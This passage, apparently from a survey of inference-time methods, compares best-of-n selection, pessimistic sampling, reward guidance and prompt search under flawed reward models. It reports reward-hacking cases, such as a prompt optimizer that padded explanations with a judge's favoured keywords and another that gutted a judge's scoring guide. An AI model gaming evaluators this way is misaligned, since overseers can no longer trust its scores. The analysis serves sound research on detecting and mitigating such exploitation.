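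HedgeTune cannot work from proxy scores alone, because they keep rising both before and after true quality peaks. It needs an independent measure of quality at least once, such as a stronger judge model that is too expensive to run on every sample. That measure also has to cover the highest-scoring outputs. Best-of-100 returns an output from the top 3% of scores about 95% of the time, so judging a few hundred random outputs reveals little about the quality of the ones it returns. In their second test, Khalaf and colleagues had the larger model's scores for 12,600 outputs on each of 800 prompts, far more than most users would have. Faria and Smith's QAlign fixes the strength of the tilt so that it doesn't grow with the number of samples, but someone still has to choose a safe strength.

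### The coverage limit and why large n fails

Even a well-tuned n doesn't remove the damage from a flawed score, because Huang and colleagues proved a worst-case limit that applies to every selection method. They compare the method with a better output distribution π\* and define the *coverage coefficient* C as the average of π\*(y) / p0(y) over outputs drawn from π\*. If the base model is right 1% of the time, and π\* is always right and gives the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model, then C = 100.

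Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score on ordinary draws, and let quality run from 0 to 1. For any method that only draws outputs and evaluates them, and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of π\* by at least

¼ √(C ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.125, and drawing more samples cannot reduce it. An average error of 5 points on ordinary outputs can therefore cause a loss of 12.5 points when good outputs are rare. This is a worst case, in which the errors occur where they do the most harm, and a real reward model's errors may do less.

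Best-of-n can do much worse than this limit if n is too large. Since it can make an output up to n times as likely as before, favouring exactly the outputs that the score gets wrong can raise the average squared error of the returned outputs to as much as n times the ordinary figure. Up to constants, Huang and colleagues bound the loss by

C ln(1/ε) / n + ε √n.

The left-hand term falls with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output. The right-hand term accounts for errors in the score and grows with n. With ε = 0.05, it reaches 0.5 at 100 draws and 1 at 400, which makes the guarantee useless.

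Even at the best n, the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the lower limit. Ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.001 when ε = 0.001. The gap disappears if no output is much more than C times as likely under π\* as under the base model. Right-or-wrong tasks meet this condition when π\* keeps correct answers in their original proportions, so a well-tuned best-of-n is then close to optimal.

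### Pessimistic rejection sampling

In best-of-n, a single number sets both how widely the program searches and how far it trusts the score. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism. Its target distribution is

p0(y) × max(0, (r(y) − τ) / β),

where β sets the amount of caution and τ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. The program samples from it as follows.

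1. It draws n outputs and scores them.
2. It finds the τ at which max(0, (r − τ) / β) averages 1 over these outputs.
3. It goes through outputs from the base model one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, max(0, (r − τ) / β).
4. It returns the first output that it accepts.

An output's weight grows linearly with its score, so with scores between 0 and 1, no output can become more than roughly 1/β times as likely as before. This cap also limits how much the method can magnify the score's errors. Drawing more samples only brings the method closer to a fixed target. In the example with exploits, β = 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.45, and the method returns 89% correct answers and 11% exploits however many samples it draws. The method still needs a well-tuned β, because at β = 0.001 it returns only exploits.

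Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 8,192 draws per problem. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a single draw from the same model, for the weakest and the largest of their four reward models.

| Base model | Pessimism, OASST scorer | Best-of-n, OASST scorer | Pessimism, ArmoRM scorer | Best-of-n, ArmoRM scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
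| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9% | −5.6% | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3% | −3.1% | +4.8% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2% | −12.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2% | −4.4% | +29.7% | +30.5% |

With the weak scorer, best-of-n made every model less accurate than taking its first answer, and pessimism prevented this. With the better scorer, pessimism did slightly worse than best-of-n on three models and clearly worse on Mistral-7B. The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked its best β but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. With a well-chosen n, the two methods performed about equally. On this evidence, pessimism is a useful safeguard when the scorer's quality is unknown, but a better scorer helps far more.

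### The case for best-of-n by win rate

Sriraman and Block (March 2026) judge best-of-n by its win rate against an ordinary draw instead of by average true quality, and prove that it is optimal when n is well chosen. They measure the score's error by δ, the share of pairs of ordinary draws that the score ranks wrongly.

For coverage, they use the amount by which π\* exceeds M times the base distribution, added up over all outputs. Call this the excess at M. It is zero if no output is more than M times likelier under π\*. They prove that, in the worst case, every method loses at least a constant times the smallest possible value of

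M δ + (excess at M).

Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor, so a more complicated method could improve on it only a little by this measure. In some constructed cases, inference-time pessimism has a far worse win rate than a simple alternative.

Each side's assumptions have drawbacks. Assuming a small squared error gives a guarantee about average quality, which takes into account how bad the bad outputs are. But squared error depends on the scale of the score. Multiplying every score by ten would make the error much larger, even though best-of-n would return the same outputs. Counting misranked pairs avoids this problem but gives no guarantee about average quality. If 1% of returned answers are bad, they lower the win rate by at most one percentage point, whether they cause serious harm or are only a little dull.

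The more favorable assessment of best-of-n is therefore much less convincing where rare failures matter most. It also doesn't show that large n is safe. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the damage from misranking grows in proportion to n, and they agree that best-of-n's performance eventually declines as n increases.

To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n outputs and returning a random one from the top n/M instead of the best one. In the example with exploits, M = 10 means choosing at random from the top 10% of scores. Nine tenths of those outputs are correct, so with a large pool the method returns a correct answer about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for best-of-n at its peak. At M = 100 it returns almost nothing but exploits, so M needs tuning just as β does. The method is simpler than pessimism because it only requires sorting the scores. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n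 to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n isn't a concern.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Pessimism and the top-fraction rule treat all outputs with the same score alike. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, April 2026) introduces *caution*, a method meant to identify which individual scores deserve less trust. A reward model is likely to be least reliable on answers unlike its usual inputs. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The network's predictions are accurate on familiar kinds of answers but tend to be poor on unusual ones, so the program subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score before choosing the highest. Training needs prompts but no labels, and the extra computation per answer is about as much as scoring it.

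Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST scorer, using up to n = 512 draws. They trained the small network only on GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard is a mix of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K, best n / 512 | MATH-500, best n / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n / 512 |
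|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The paper reports relative gains on GSM8K of 4.2% over the reward model's peak accuracy and 15.5% over its final accuracy. The 15.5% compares caution at its best n with the plain reward model at 512 draws. With 512 draws for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, which is still large. Caution also improved on the peak accuracy of best-of-n, which pessimism did not do in its results.

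The bottom row shows that ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best on both benchmarks that the small network had not trained on. Caution therefore did well partly because this reward model was so poor on those tasks. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompts require the final answer in a set form. In the paper's examples, the reward model gave a higher score to a long wrong answer that didn't follow this form, while caution favored a short correct one that did. With a stronger reward model, the caution penalty could instead remove answers that are unusual because they are very good.

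The small network also has to be a somewhat bad predictor. Versions that predicted the reward model's features more accurately gave lower accuracy at 512 draws, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Using a random network's features instead of the reward model's worked much less well. On GSM8K with 512 draws, this raised accuracy from 71.2% to at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution, and its accuracy at the best n never exceeded the plain reward model's.

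## Reward exploitation when the distribution is shifted

A shifting method can exploit a score only if it uses that score. A steering vector computed from a difference of means and applied at a strength fixed in advance may damage the text, but it can't exploit a reward model that wasn't used to build it. The same is true of a fixed caption or a hand-written instruction. Classifier-free guidance is a partial exception because, with a weight above 1, it raises the model's own implied estimate of how well a picture fits the caption, and that estimate can be wrong.

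Exploitation becomes possible once someone optimizes part of the method against a score. Reward-gradient guidance does this at every step, prompt search at every revision, and training a steering vector to raise a score before generation starts. Tuning the strength to raise a score also counts. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that common preference models, including HPSv2 and ImageReward, are strongly biased towards pictures made with a large guidance weight. Someone who tries several weights and keeps the one with the highest ImageReward score may therefore end up with more guidance than viewers would choose.

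Evaluations of steering also need to distinguish exploitation from damage to the text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a judge model that separately records whether an answer exploits the stated metric, how well it serves the request, and whether it is empty, cut off or stuck in a loop. Without the last check, a vector that breaks the text could appear to prevent exploitation.

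### Gradient guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Singhal and colleagues compared reward gradients with selection on Stable Diffusion 1.5. All the methods in the table except the single picture aimed to raise the ImageReward score. GenEval measures whether a picture matches its prompt, and the Human Preference Score (HPS) comes from a different preference model.

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS | Seconds |
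|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 0.187 | 0.44 | 0.245 | 2.4 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.668 | 0.45 | 0.245 | 20 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.737 | 0.52 | 0.265 | 7.3 |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 4 particles | 0.898 | 0.54 | 0.263 | 8.1 |

Gradient guidance raised the optimized score by 0.48, compared with 0.55 for best-of-4, but it raised GenEval by only 0.01, compared with 0.08. HPS didn't change. Gradient guidance was also the slowest method.

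Exploitation would explain this pattern, since the gradient may add details that raise the ImageReward score but not HPS or GenEval. There are other possible explanations. GenEval uses different prompts from ImageReward and HPS, so a real gain might not carry over to it, although the unchanged HPS makes this less likely. The sampler may also overshoot and damage the pictures. Or the gradient may improve colours and textures but be unable to change what GenEval checks, such as whether a frisbee is above a truck. The comparison covers one model and one guidance strength, and a gentler gradient might have done better on GenEval.

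In Singhal and colleagues' toxicity test, gradient guidance raised the toxicity of SSD-LM's texts without exploiting the classifier that supplied the gradient. That classifier rated 22.3% of the guided texts as toxic, up from 0.4%, and a second classifier that played no part in the guidance showed a similar rise, from 1.2% to 22.6%. However, the text became much less fluent, with perplexity rising from 23.2 to 40.3. Best-of-8 kept perplexity at 23.0, but the second classifier rated only 8.1% of its texts as toxic.

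### Overshoot with a perfect score

Reward guidance can overshoot its target even when the score has no errors, as in the earlier Gaussian example. This happens when a program uses only one or a few samples to estimate the average of exp(λr) over the possible finished outputs. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) attribute some of what people call reward hacking to this overshoot.

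Suppose that the base distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is −(x − 2)², and λ = 1. Their formulas for guidance with one sample per estimate then give:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1 | −5.00 | 0 |
| Tilted | 1.33 | 0.33 | −0.78 | 1.10 |
| One-sample guidance | 2.15 | 0.14 | −0.16 | 2.88 |

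On average, the guided samples overshoot 2, where the reward peaks, and they end up 2.6 times as far from the base distribution as the target is. An exact tilt would need a λ of about 4 to reach the same reward. Even if the score is perfect, this overshoot reduces variety and realism, though it isn't exploitation. If the score is flawed, guidance pushes the samples towards its errors much more strongly than someone who picked a cautious λ intended.

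Using more samples per estimate helps slowly. With k samples, the result differs from the one-sample result by at most a constant times √(ln k), while the compute grows in proportion to k. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead reduce the reward's weight while the finished output is still uncertain:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λσₜ²),

where σₜ² is the variance of the finished output given the current noisy one. In the example, the weight starts at a third of λ and rises to λ as the noise disappears. This corrects the overshoot exactly for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and requires no extra computation. For a real image model, the user has to tune the assumed variance.

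This was tested on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image model. When the reward was blueness, ordinary guidance produced a flat blue picture without the artist that the prompt asked for. With a reward for brightness in one corner, the welder disappeared from the scene. With ImageReward, the picture of an archaeologist left out the brush that the prompt mentioned. The damped version kept the artist, the welder and the brush. These are individual pictures, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

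Dandapanthula and Boffi also prove that sampled reward guidance can fail to make the better of two separate kinds of output more likely. Suppose the base distribution has two equally likely clusters, one on each side of zero, and the reward is 0 on one side and a fixed negative value on the other. The reward's gradient is zero within each side, so guidance leaves the split at 50–50. Best-of-4 returns an output from the better side 94% of the time. This could help explain the Stable Diffusion results, because getting the right objects in the picture is more like landing in the right cluster than adjusting a colour.

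*Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general correction for biased guidance, treating complete guided runs as proposals in a Metropolis-Hastings chain. The chain accepts or rejects each run using a weight that accounts for the guidance. With enough proposals, the outputs approach the tilted distribution for the chosen λ, but as with QAlign, someone still has to choose a safe λ.

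### Following the gradient much further

*Noise optimization* uses the reward gradient more aggressively. It generates a picture, computes how the score would change with the random noise that produced it, adjusts the noise, and repeats. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested DNO, an existing version of this method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 45 animal prompts and 50 rounds per picture. DNO tried to raise a model's rating of aesthetic quality. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and GPT-4o judged whether each picture was better than an ordinary one.

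| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Preferred to an ordinary picture | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 24.07 | 56% | 1.6 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42% | 5 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60% | 5 |

An ordinary picture scores 5.37 for aesthetics, so DNO's gain was about five times that of best-of-50, but DNO's pictures matched the prompts less well. The percentages in the table correspond to 25, 19 and 27 of the 45 prompts, so those differences could partly be chance. Two other results strengthen the case that DNO exploited the reward. When the score measured darkness, DNO returned almost completely black pictures that left out the white cat in the prompt. The 100 participants in a study preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80% of comparisons.

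MIRA optimizes the noise with a penalty based on an estimate of how far the distribution of pictures has shifted. Limiting how much the noise changes is not enough, because a tiny change can produce a very different picture. The penalty eliminated 92% of DNO's gain in aesthetic score. When both methods ran for the same time, GPT-4o rated MIRA above best-of-50 on 53% of prompts, so in this test gradient optimization with the penalty was about as good as selection.

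*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which a small change to an image greatly raises a classifier's output without adding anything meaningful. A gradient points directly towards such changes, while selection can return an image containing one only if the model happens to sample it.

Other flaws in reward models are ordinary enough for either family to exploit. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that preference models can rate an attractive face higher despite visible artefacts, and that attractiveness can override the prompt when generation is optimized for preference. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used reward models fail to penalize structural artefacts. That result comes from training, but guidance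 and selection also use the same kinds of reward model. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports that searching over samples also overfits to the scorer's biases. For example, an aesthetic scorer may favour a beautiful picture that ignores details in the prompt.

### A prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary

Prompt search can find a flaw in a score without using gradients. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system in which a language model flagged problem clauses and explained each one. A judge model checked whether the explanations agreed with those of human reviewers, and an optimizer rewrote the prompt to raise the pass rate.

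The judge weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimizer exploited this by changing the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

The separate measure of precision makes this a convincing case of exploitation, but the 57-point gain is rough. The results come from single runs, and most of the suites that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases. No single group of fewer than 65 answers could give both percentages, so the number of scored answers probably changed between the two measurements.

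A prompt that tells the model to use terms the judge favours applies that exploit to every later input, even when the system draws only one answer. With best-of-n, an exploit has to appear in the pool for each new question, so some questions are unaffected. But an exploit in a prompt is easier to spot, because a reviewer can read the prompt and ask why every explanation needs the same preamble, whereas someone checking best-of-n has to look for a pattern across many winning answers.

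Two other failures in the same report would have been easy to spot in the prompt text. In one, a data bug marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The system's correct warnings then counted as mistakes, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In the other, an optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving scores, and the surrounding program silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the broken prompt, which a human later noticed.

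Wahi now runs four automatic checks on every proposed edit. They limit the number of new examples, limit the number of edits, look for instructions to use tools, and test that the prompt still loads and keeps its output format. A failed check overrides a model reviewer's approval. But a preamble full of terms the judge scores highly could pass all four. Catching it requires a reviewer who recognizes the terms, or a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge.

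### Five outputs and two flawed scores

In September 2026, Wahi built a small model to compare how shifting and selection respond to different flaws. It has five possible outputs:

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

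Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B overrates the most common output, a, which is worthless.

Best-of-n selects by one proxy or the other. To represent prompting, we use a limited family of distributions, formed by multiplying the base probabilities by exp(t f) and rescaling the results to sum to 1, where f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for outputs a to e. The optimizer picks the t between −2 and 2 that gives the highest proxy score. Real prompts may not work this way, but the family reflects the idea that an instruction moves many outputs together and only in certain directions. The last row of the next table doubles the limit on t, which goes beyond Wahi's settings.

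| Method | Proxy A score | True quality under A | Proxy B score | True quality under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Prompt-like family, limit 2 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Prompt-like family, limit 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

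Under proxy A, selection first finds the good output c and then, with more draws, the overrated ones, which is the winner's curse again. The prompt-like family looks much safer than best-of-1,024 only because t is limited. Its true quality is 0.60 at the limit and falls to 0.40 if the limit is doubled. When both methods move about equally far from the base distribution, selection does better. Best-of-9 reaches a true quality of 0.68 at 1.21 nats, while the prompt-like family reaches 0.60 at 1.22 nats.

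Under proxy B, the same limit gives almost no protection. The overrated output is already common, so a small shift, or picking the highest-scoring of four draws, is enough to make it dominate. The best choice with this score is not to optimize for it at all.

An example with five outputs and hand-picked scores is enough to show that a method can look safe with one flawed score and fail with another, but not how often either pattern occurs in real systems.

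### Why distance doesn't rank the methods

Moving further from the base distribution can expose a method to more error in the score, but the KL divergence limits how much. As with prompt edits, a move of d nats adds an error of at most M√(d/2), where M is the width of the range of the score's errors.

In the five-output model, the prompt-like family moves 1.22 nats under proxy A and adds 0.20 of error, against a bound of 0.78. Under proxy B, it moves 0.44 nats and adds 0.39 of error, against a bound of 0.44. The second move is about a third as long but adds about twice as much error, because it goes straight towards the overrated output.

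The bound is also useful only for shifts of up to 2 nats. Beyond that it exceeds M, the most the average error can change. By the usual formula, best-of-n reaches 2 nats at about 19 draws.

Wahi gives an even simpler counterexample. Three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, but the score gives the second one a 1 and the others a 0. One method can stay at the base distribution or move to probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%. Another can stay or move to 33%, 40% and 27%. The first can move 0.28 nats and the second only 0.013. Yet the score overstates quality by up to 0.40 for the second method and by at most 0.33, the error at the base distribution, for the first, because the first method's move makes the overrated output less likely.

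A ranking does follow in one case, when one method can produce every distribution that another can. The first method's worst possible overestimate is then at least as large as the second's. This seldom applies to prompting and selection, since each can usually produce distributions that the other can't. The ranking also doesn't show which exploits an optimizer will find with a given amount of compute.

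### Whether either family is safer

Wahi concludes that no safety ranking of the methods holds in every case, and the evidence supports this. Which method is safer depends mainly on which outputs the score gets wrong. If it overrates strange outputs that the model almost never produces, selection with a small n is safer than following the gradient, because those outputs will rarely be among the samples. If it overrates common outputs, selection doesn't offer this protection. A large n also removes much of the protection against rare errors, which is why best-of-n with a weak reward model was less accurate than a single answer.

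For images, raw reward gradients seem riskier than selecting from a few samples. The ImageReward and noise optimization experiments both suggest this, but both used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and neither varied the strength of both methods. Damping, or a penalty on how far the images move, may remove much of the difference.

It is less clear how prompt search compares with selection, because Wahi's case of the copied vocabulary had no selection method to compare with. Prompt search has a practical advantage if a team tests the final prompt on independent cases, since one test then covers all later use. Without that test, prompt search is worse, because any exploit in the prompt also carries over to all later use. To compare the two directly, researchers could optimize prompts and run best-of-n against the same flawed judge, over a range of search budgets and values of n, then compare independently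 measured quality where both methods reach the same proxy score.

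## Using both: shifting the pool and then selecting from it

A system can also shift the distribution and then select among draws from it. If each draw is good with probability p and the checker is sound, best-of-n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The two steps combine well because shifting changes p while selection changes n.

If a model is right 2% of the time, best-of-16 succeeds 28% of the time. If a better prompt raises that 2% to 10%, best-of-16 succeeds 81% of the time. Matching that with the old prompt would take about 83 samples. Making right answers five times as likely moves the distribution by only 0.08 nats if the proportions among right answers and among wrong ones stay the same. A real prompt will usually move it further because it changes those proportions too.

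With an imperfect checker, the shift can also raise the limit on the success rate, which extra draws can't do. Suppose the checker passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. At p = 2%, only 51% of the answers that pass are right, so no number of draws can raise the success rate above 51%. At p = 10%, the limit is 85%, provided the checker doesn't pass a larger share of wrong answers after the shift. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues similarly note that with imperfect reward models, the chance of selecting the correct answer may not approach one, even at large n. To address this, they resample the pool many times, estimate which answer best-of-n would return most often, and return that one.

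The bound Sriraman and Block proved for best-of-n suggests the same benefit. A model that is always right makes right answers 50 times as likely as a model with p = 2%, but only 10 times as likely as one with p = 10%. After the shift, n can therefore be about a fifth as large, which also cuts the damage from misranking to about a fifth. This is an inference, since their theorem doesn't cover shifts, and it assumes the reward model ranks the new pool as accurately as the old one.

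### When extra draws stop helping

The 81% figure assumes that p is 10% on every problem. The prompted model could reach the same average by solving a few problems reliably and failing on the rest.

| Chance that a draw is right | One draw | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every problem | 2% | 28% |
| 10% on every problem | 10% | 81% |
| 50% on a fifth of problems, 0% on the rest | 10% | 20% |
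| 100% on a tenth of problems, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% |

In the last two rows, the shift makes a single draw five times as accurate but makes best-of-16 less accurate. This can happen when a prompt leads the model to use only one method, so that all sixteen attempts at a problem fail in the same way.

The same thing can happen with a graded score. If scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 16 draws averages 1.77. A shift that raises the mean to 0.5 but halves the standard deviation lowers that average to 1.38. The best draw from the shifted pool averages higher only with three or fewer draws. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training models for best-of-n, where the objective rewards a strong upper tail and gives little weight to the average output.

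A team that plans to use best-of-16 should therefore compare prompts by their best-of-16 results, not by single answers. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning* (2025) applies this by choosing the prompt and the selection strategy (best-of-n or majority voting) together. Its algorithm is inspired by sequential halving, which gives every option a few trials, drops the worse half, and gives the rest more trials.

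Selection can also deal with near-duplicates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how AlphaCode, an early code-generation system, sampled a large number of programs, then filtered them and clustered them by behaviour to produce a small set of submissions. Clustering keeps many versions of one program from using up the submissions, but it can't add an approach that is missing from the samples.

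### Steering the candidates apart

The steering method that Zhu and colleagues introduced in January 2026 tries to widen the pool by pushing parallel runs in different directions. In their test-writing experiment, steering raised the share of lines that Qwen3-1.7B's 20 tests together covered from 60% to 91%, and the share that a single test covered from 57% to 82%. The other 19 tests therefore added 9 percentage points instead of 3, but most of the improvement came from better individual tests.

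On Gemma-1.1-2B, steering raised coverage by the full set of tests from 5% to 35%, but one test alone already reached 34%, so the others added little. Steering also lowered the share of tests with valid syntax from 90% to 80%. It added little time in three of the four combinations of model and task. In the fourth, idea generation with Qwen2.5-3B, the time per question rose from 3.0 to 5.0 seconds.

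These experiments measure the coverage of the whole pool, not the accuracy of an answer chosen from it. A test suite can use all 20 tests, whereas best-of-n has to find the one good answer among 20. A more varied pool plausibly helps best-of-n too, but the coverage results don't establish that.

### Putting high-scoring answers in the prompt

*Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) starts from the coverage problem, which is that a selection rule can rarely find a high-reward answer if the model almost never produces one.

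1. The program retrieves high-reward examples relevant to the question and the task.
2. The model rewrites those examples in the format and style that the task needs.
3. The rewritten examples go into the prompt, which shifts the distribution towards high-reward answers.
4. The program draws N answers from the shifted distribution and selects among them with a reward model.

Lei and colleagues report better results than before on mathematics and safety tests with the same number of draws, N, and equal results with fewer. The method reached 88.7% on GSM8K and 54.4% on MATH-500. One possible drawback is that all N draws use the same examples, so they may all fail if those examples share an approach that doesn't suit the question.

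The examples can also come from the model's own earlier draws. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), a program samples eight outputs, scores them, lists them from worst to best in the prompt, and asks the model for a better one. When this is repeated, the scores from each round shift the distribution for the next. The paper bounds the shift for a single round in a simplified model, but this doesn't guarantee steady improvement or limit the total shift over many rounds. If ten rounds each doubled an output's probability, that output would end up 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start.

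### Gradient guidance inside a particle method

Feynman-Kac steering, which copies promising partial pictures, can also use reward gradients to propose each step. The program then has to correct for the gradient, or the reward would count twice. Singhal and colleagues do this by multiplying each particle's weight by

(probability of the step under the base model) / (probability of the step under guidance).

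Guidance makes good outputs easier to find without changing the target distribution, because the sampler reweights the particles to correct for it. If guidance makes a step twice as likely, the sampler halves the particle's weight. Suppose 1% of outputs are good under the base model and half are good under the target distribution. Four particles drawn from the base model include a good one only 4% of the time. If guidance raises the share of good outputs to 20%, four particles include one 59% of the time. The target multiplies the weight of good outputs by 99, so a good particle gets a weight of 99 × 0.01/0.2, or 4.95, and a bad one gets 0.99/0.8, or 1.24. With many particles, the good and bad ones then have equal total weight, as the target requires.

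With only four particles, the correction can't do much, because it can select only from the samples that guidance produced. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the gradient raised ImageReward from 0.898 to 1.290. GenEval, which measures whether a picture matches its prompt, rose only from 0.54 to 0.56, and the Human Preference Score (HPS) from 0.263 to 0.268. The time per run rose from 8.1 to 55 seconds.

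Going from one picture to four particles without the gradient raised ImageReward by 0.71 and GenEval by 0.10. Per point of ImageReward, the gradient therefore improved GenEval about a third as much as adding particles did. Some of the difference may be due to diminishing returns instead of exploitation. But adding particles seems to be a faster way to get the same benefit. In a separate test that averaged over all the particles, going from four to eight without the gradient raised GenEval from 0.540 to 0.561. That step should take about 16 seconds.

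Guided proposals may be more useful when the wanted outputs are rare. In the toxicity test on SSD-LM, guidance with a learned reward raised the share of toxic texts from 39% to 56.3%.

### Linking mild and strong sharpening

The parallel chains that Theodoropoulos and colleagues introduced in September 2026 combine exploration and selection continuously. Swaps pass likely texts from chains with a low exponent α up to chains with a higher one. Two neighbouring chains swap texts with probability

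min( 1, exp( (α_high − α_low) × (log p0(y_low) − log p0(y_high)) ) ),

where y_low is the text held by the chain with the lower α. With exponents of 2 and 4, a text that is 1 nat less likely than its neighbour's moves up 14% of the time, and one that is 5 nats less likely almost never does. The exponents therefore can't be too far apart. Theodoropoulos and colleagues start with equal ratios, such as 1, 2 and 4, and adjust the middle values until all neighbouring pairs swap about equally often. Swaps need no extra forward passes, because the program has already computed both probabilities.

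The longer single chain and the unlinked chains used about as much computation as the linked chains, so these controls help separate the effect of swapping from that of extra computation. The table gives single-answer accuracy for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 83.9 | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| One longer chain | 85.6 | 59.1 | 75.3 |
| Several chains, no swaps | 86.0 | 57.6 | 76.7 |
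| Several chains with swaps | 88.0 | 60.1 | 78.3 |

Swaps also helped on Qwen3-4B, and they helped when the program took a majority vote over all the chains. The largest gain was on GPQA, where Qwen3-4B's majority-vote score rose from 48.5 to 55.1. The other eleven margins are under 3 points, and on AIME's 60 problems, 1.6 points is a single problem. The consistency across all twelve comparisons is better evidence than any one of them. Adding a vote to swaps raised scores further, and Qwen3-8B reached 90.0 on MATH500, 61.6 on GPQA and 81.7 on AIME with both.

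### One score or two

Using the same score to shift the pool and then select from it has the same effect as selecting more strongly on that score. If every candidate is the best of m draws, the best of n such candidates is exactly the best of m × n draws. Similarly, tilting by λ₁ and then by λ₂ with the same score is equivalent to tilting once by λ₁ + λ₂. The second stage doesn't check the first, because both stages share the score's errors.

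In the earlier example with exploits, right answers make up 10% of the base distribution and score 0.9, while exploits make up 1% and score 1. Tilting by this score with λ = 3 raises right answers to 58% and exploits to 8%. The table gives the chance of returning a right answer. Under the "separate score", exploits score 0.

| Pool | Score used to select | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
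| Base | Flawed score | 33% | 70% |
| Shifted by the flawed score | Flawed score | 71% | 27% |
| Base | Separate score | 34% | 81% |
| Shifted by the flawed score | Separate score | 97% | over 99.9% |

When the flawed score is used for both the shift and the selection, accuracy peaks at 74% with three draws, compared with 73% at 23 draws without the shift. The shift saves computation but hardly raises the best achievable accuracy. Someone who kept using 16 draws after adding the shift would get much lower accuracy than before.

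This example assumes a second score without the first one's flaw. The closest measurements come from Singhal and colleagues, who also ran Feynman-Kac steering on image models fine-tuned on human preferences. Fine-tuning changes the pool in a similar way to a shifting method, but it isn't one because it changes the weights. All three rows use four particles, selected using ImageReward, on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

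| Source of the shift | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 0.55 | 0.263 |
| ImageReward gradient | 1.290 | 0.56 | 0.268 |
| Fine-tuning on human preferences | 0.885 | 0.58 | 0.276 |

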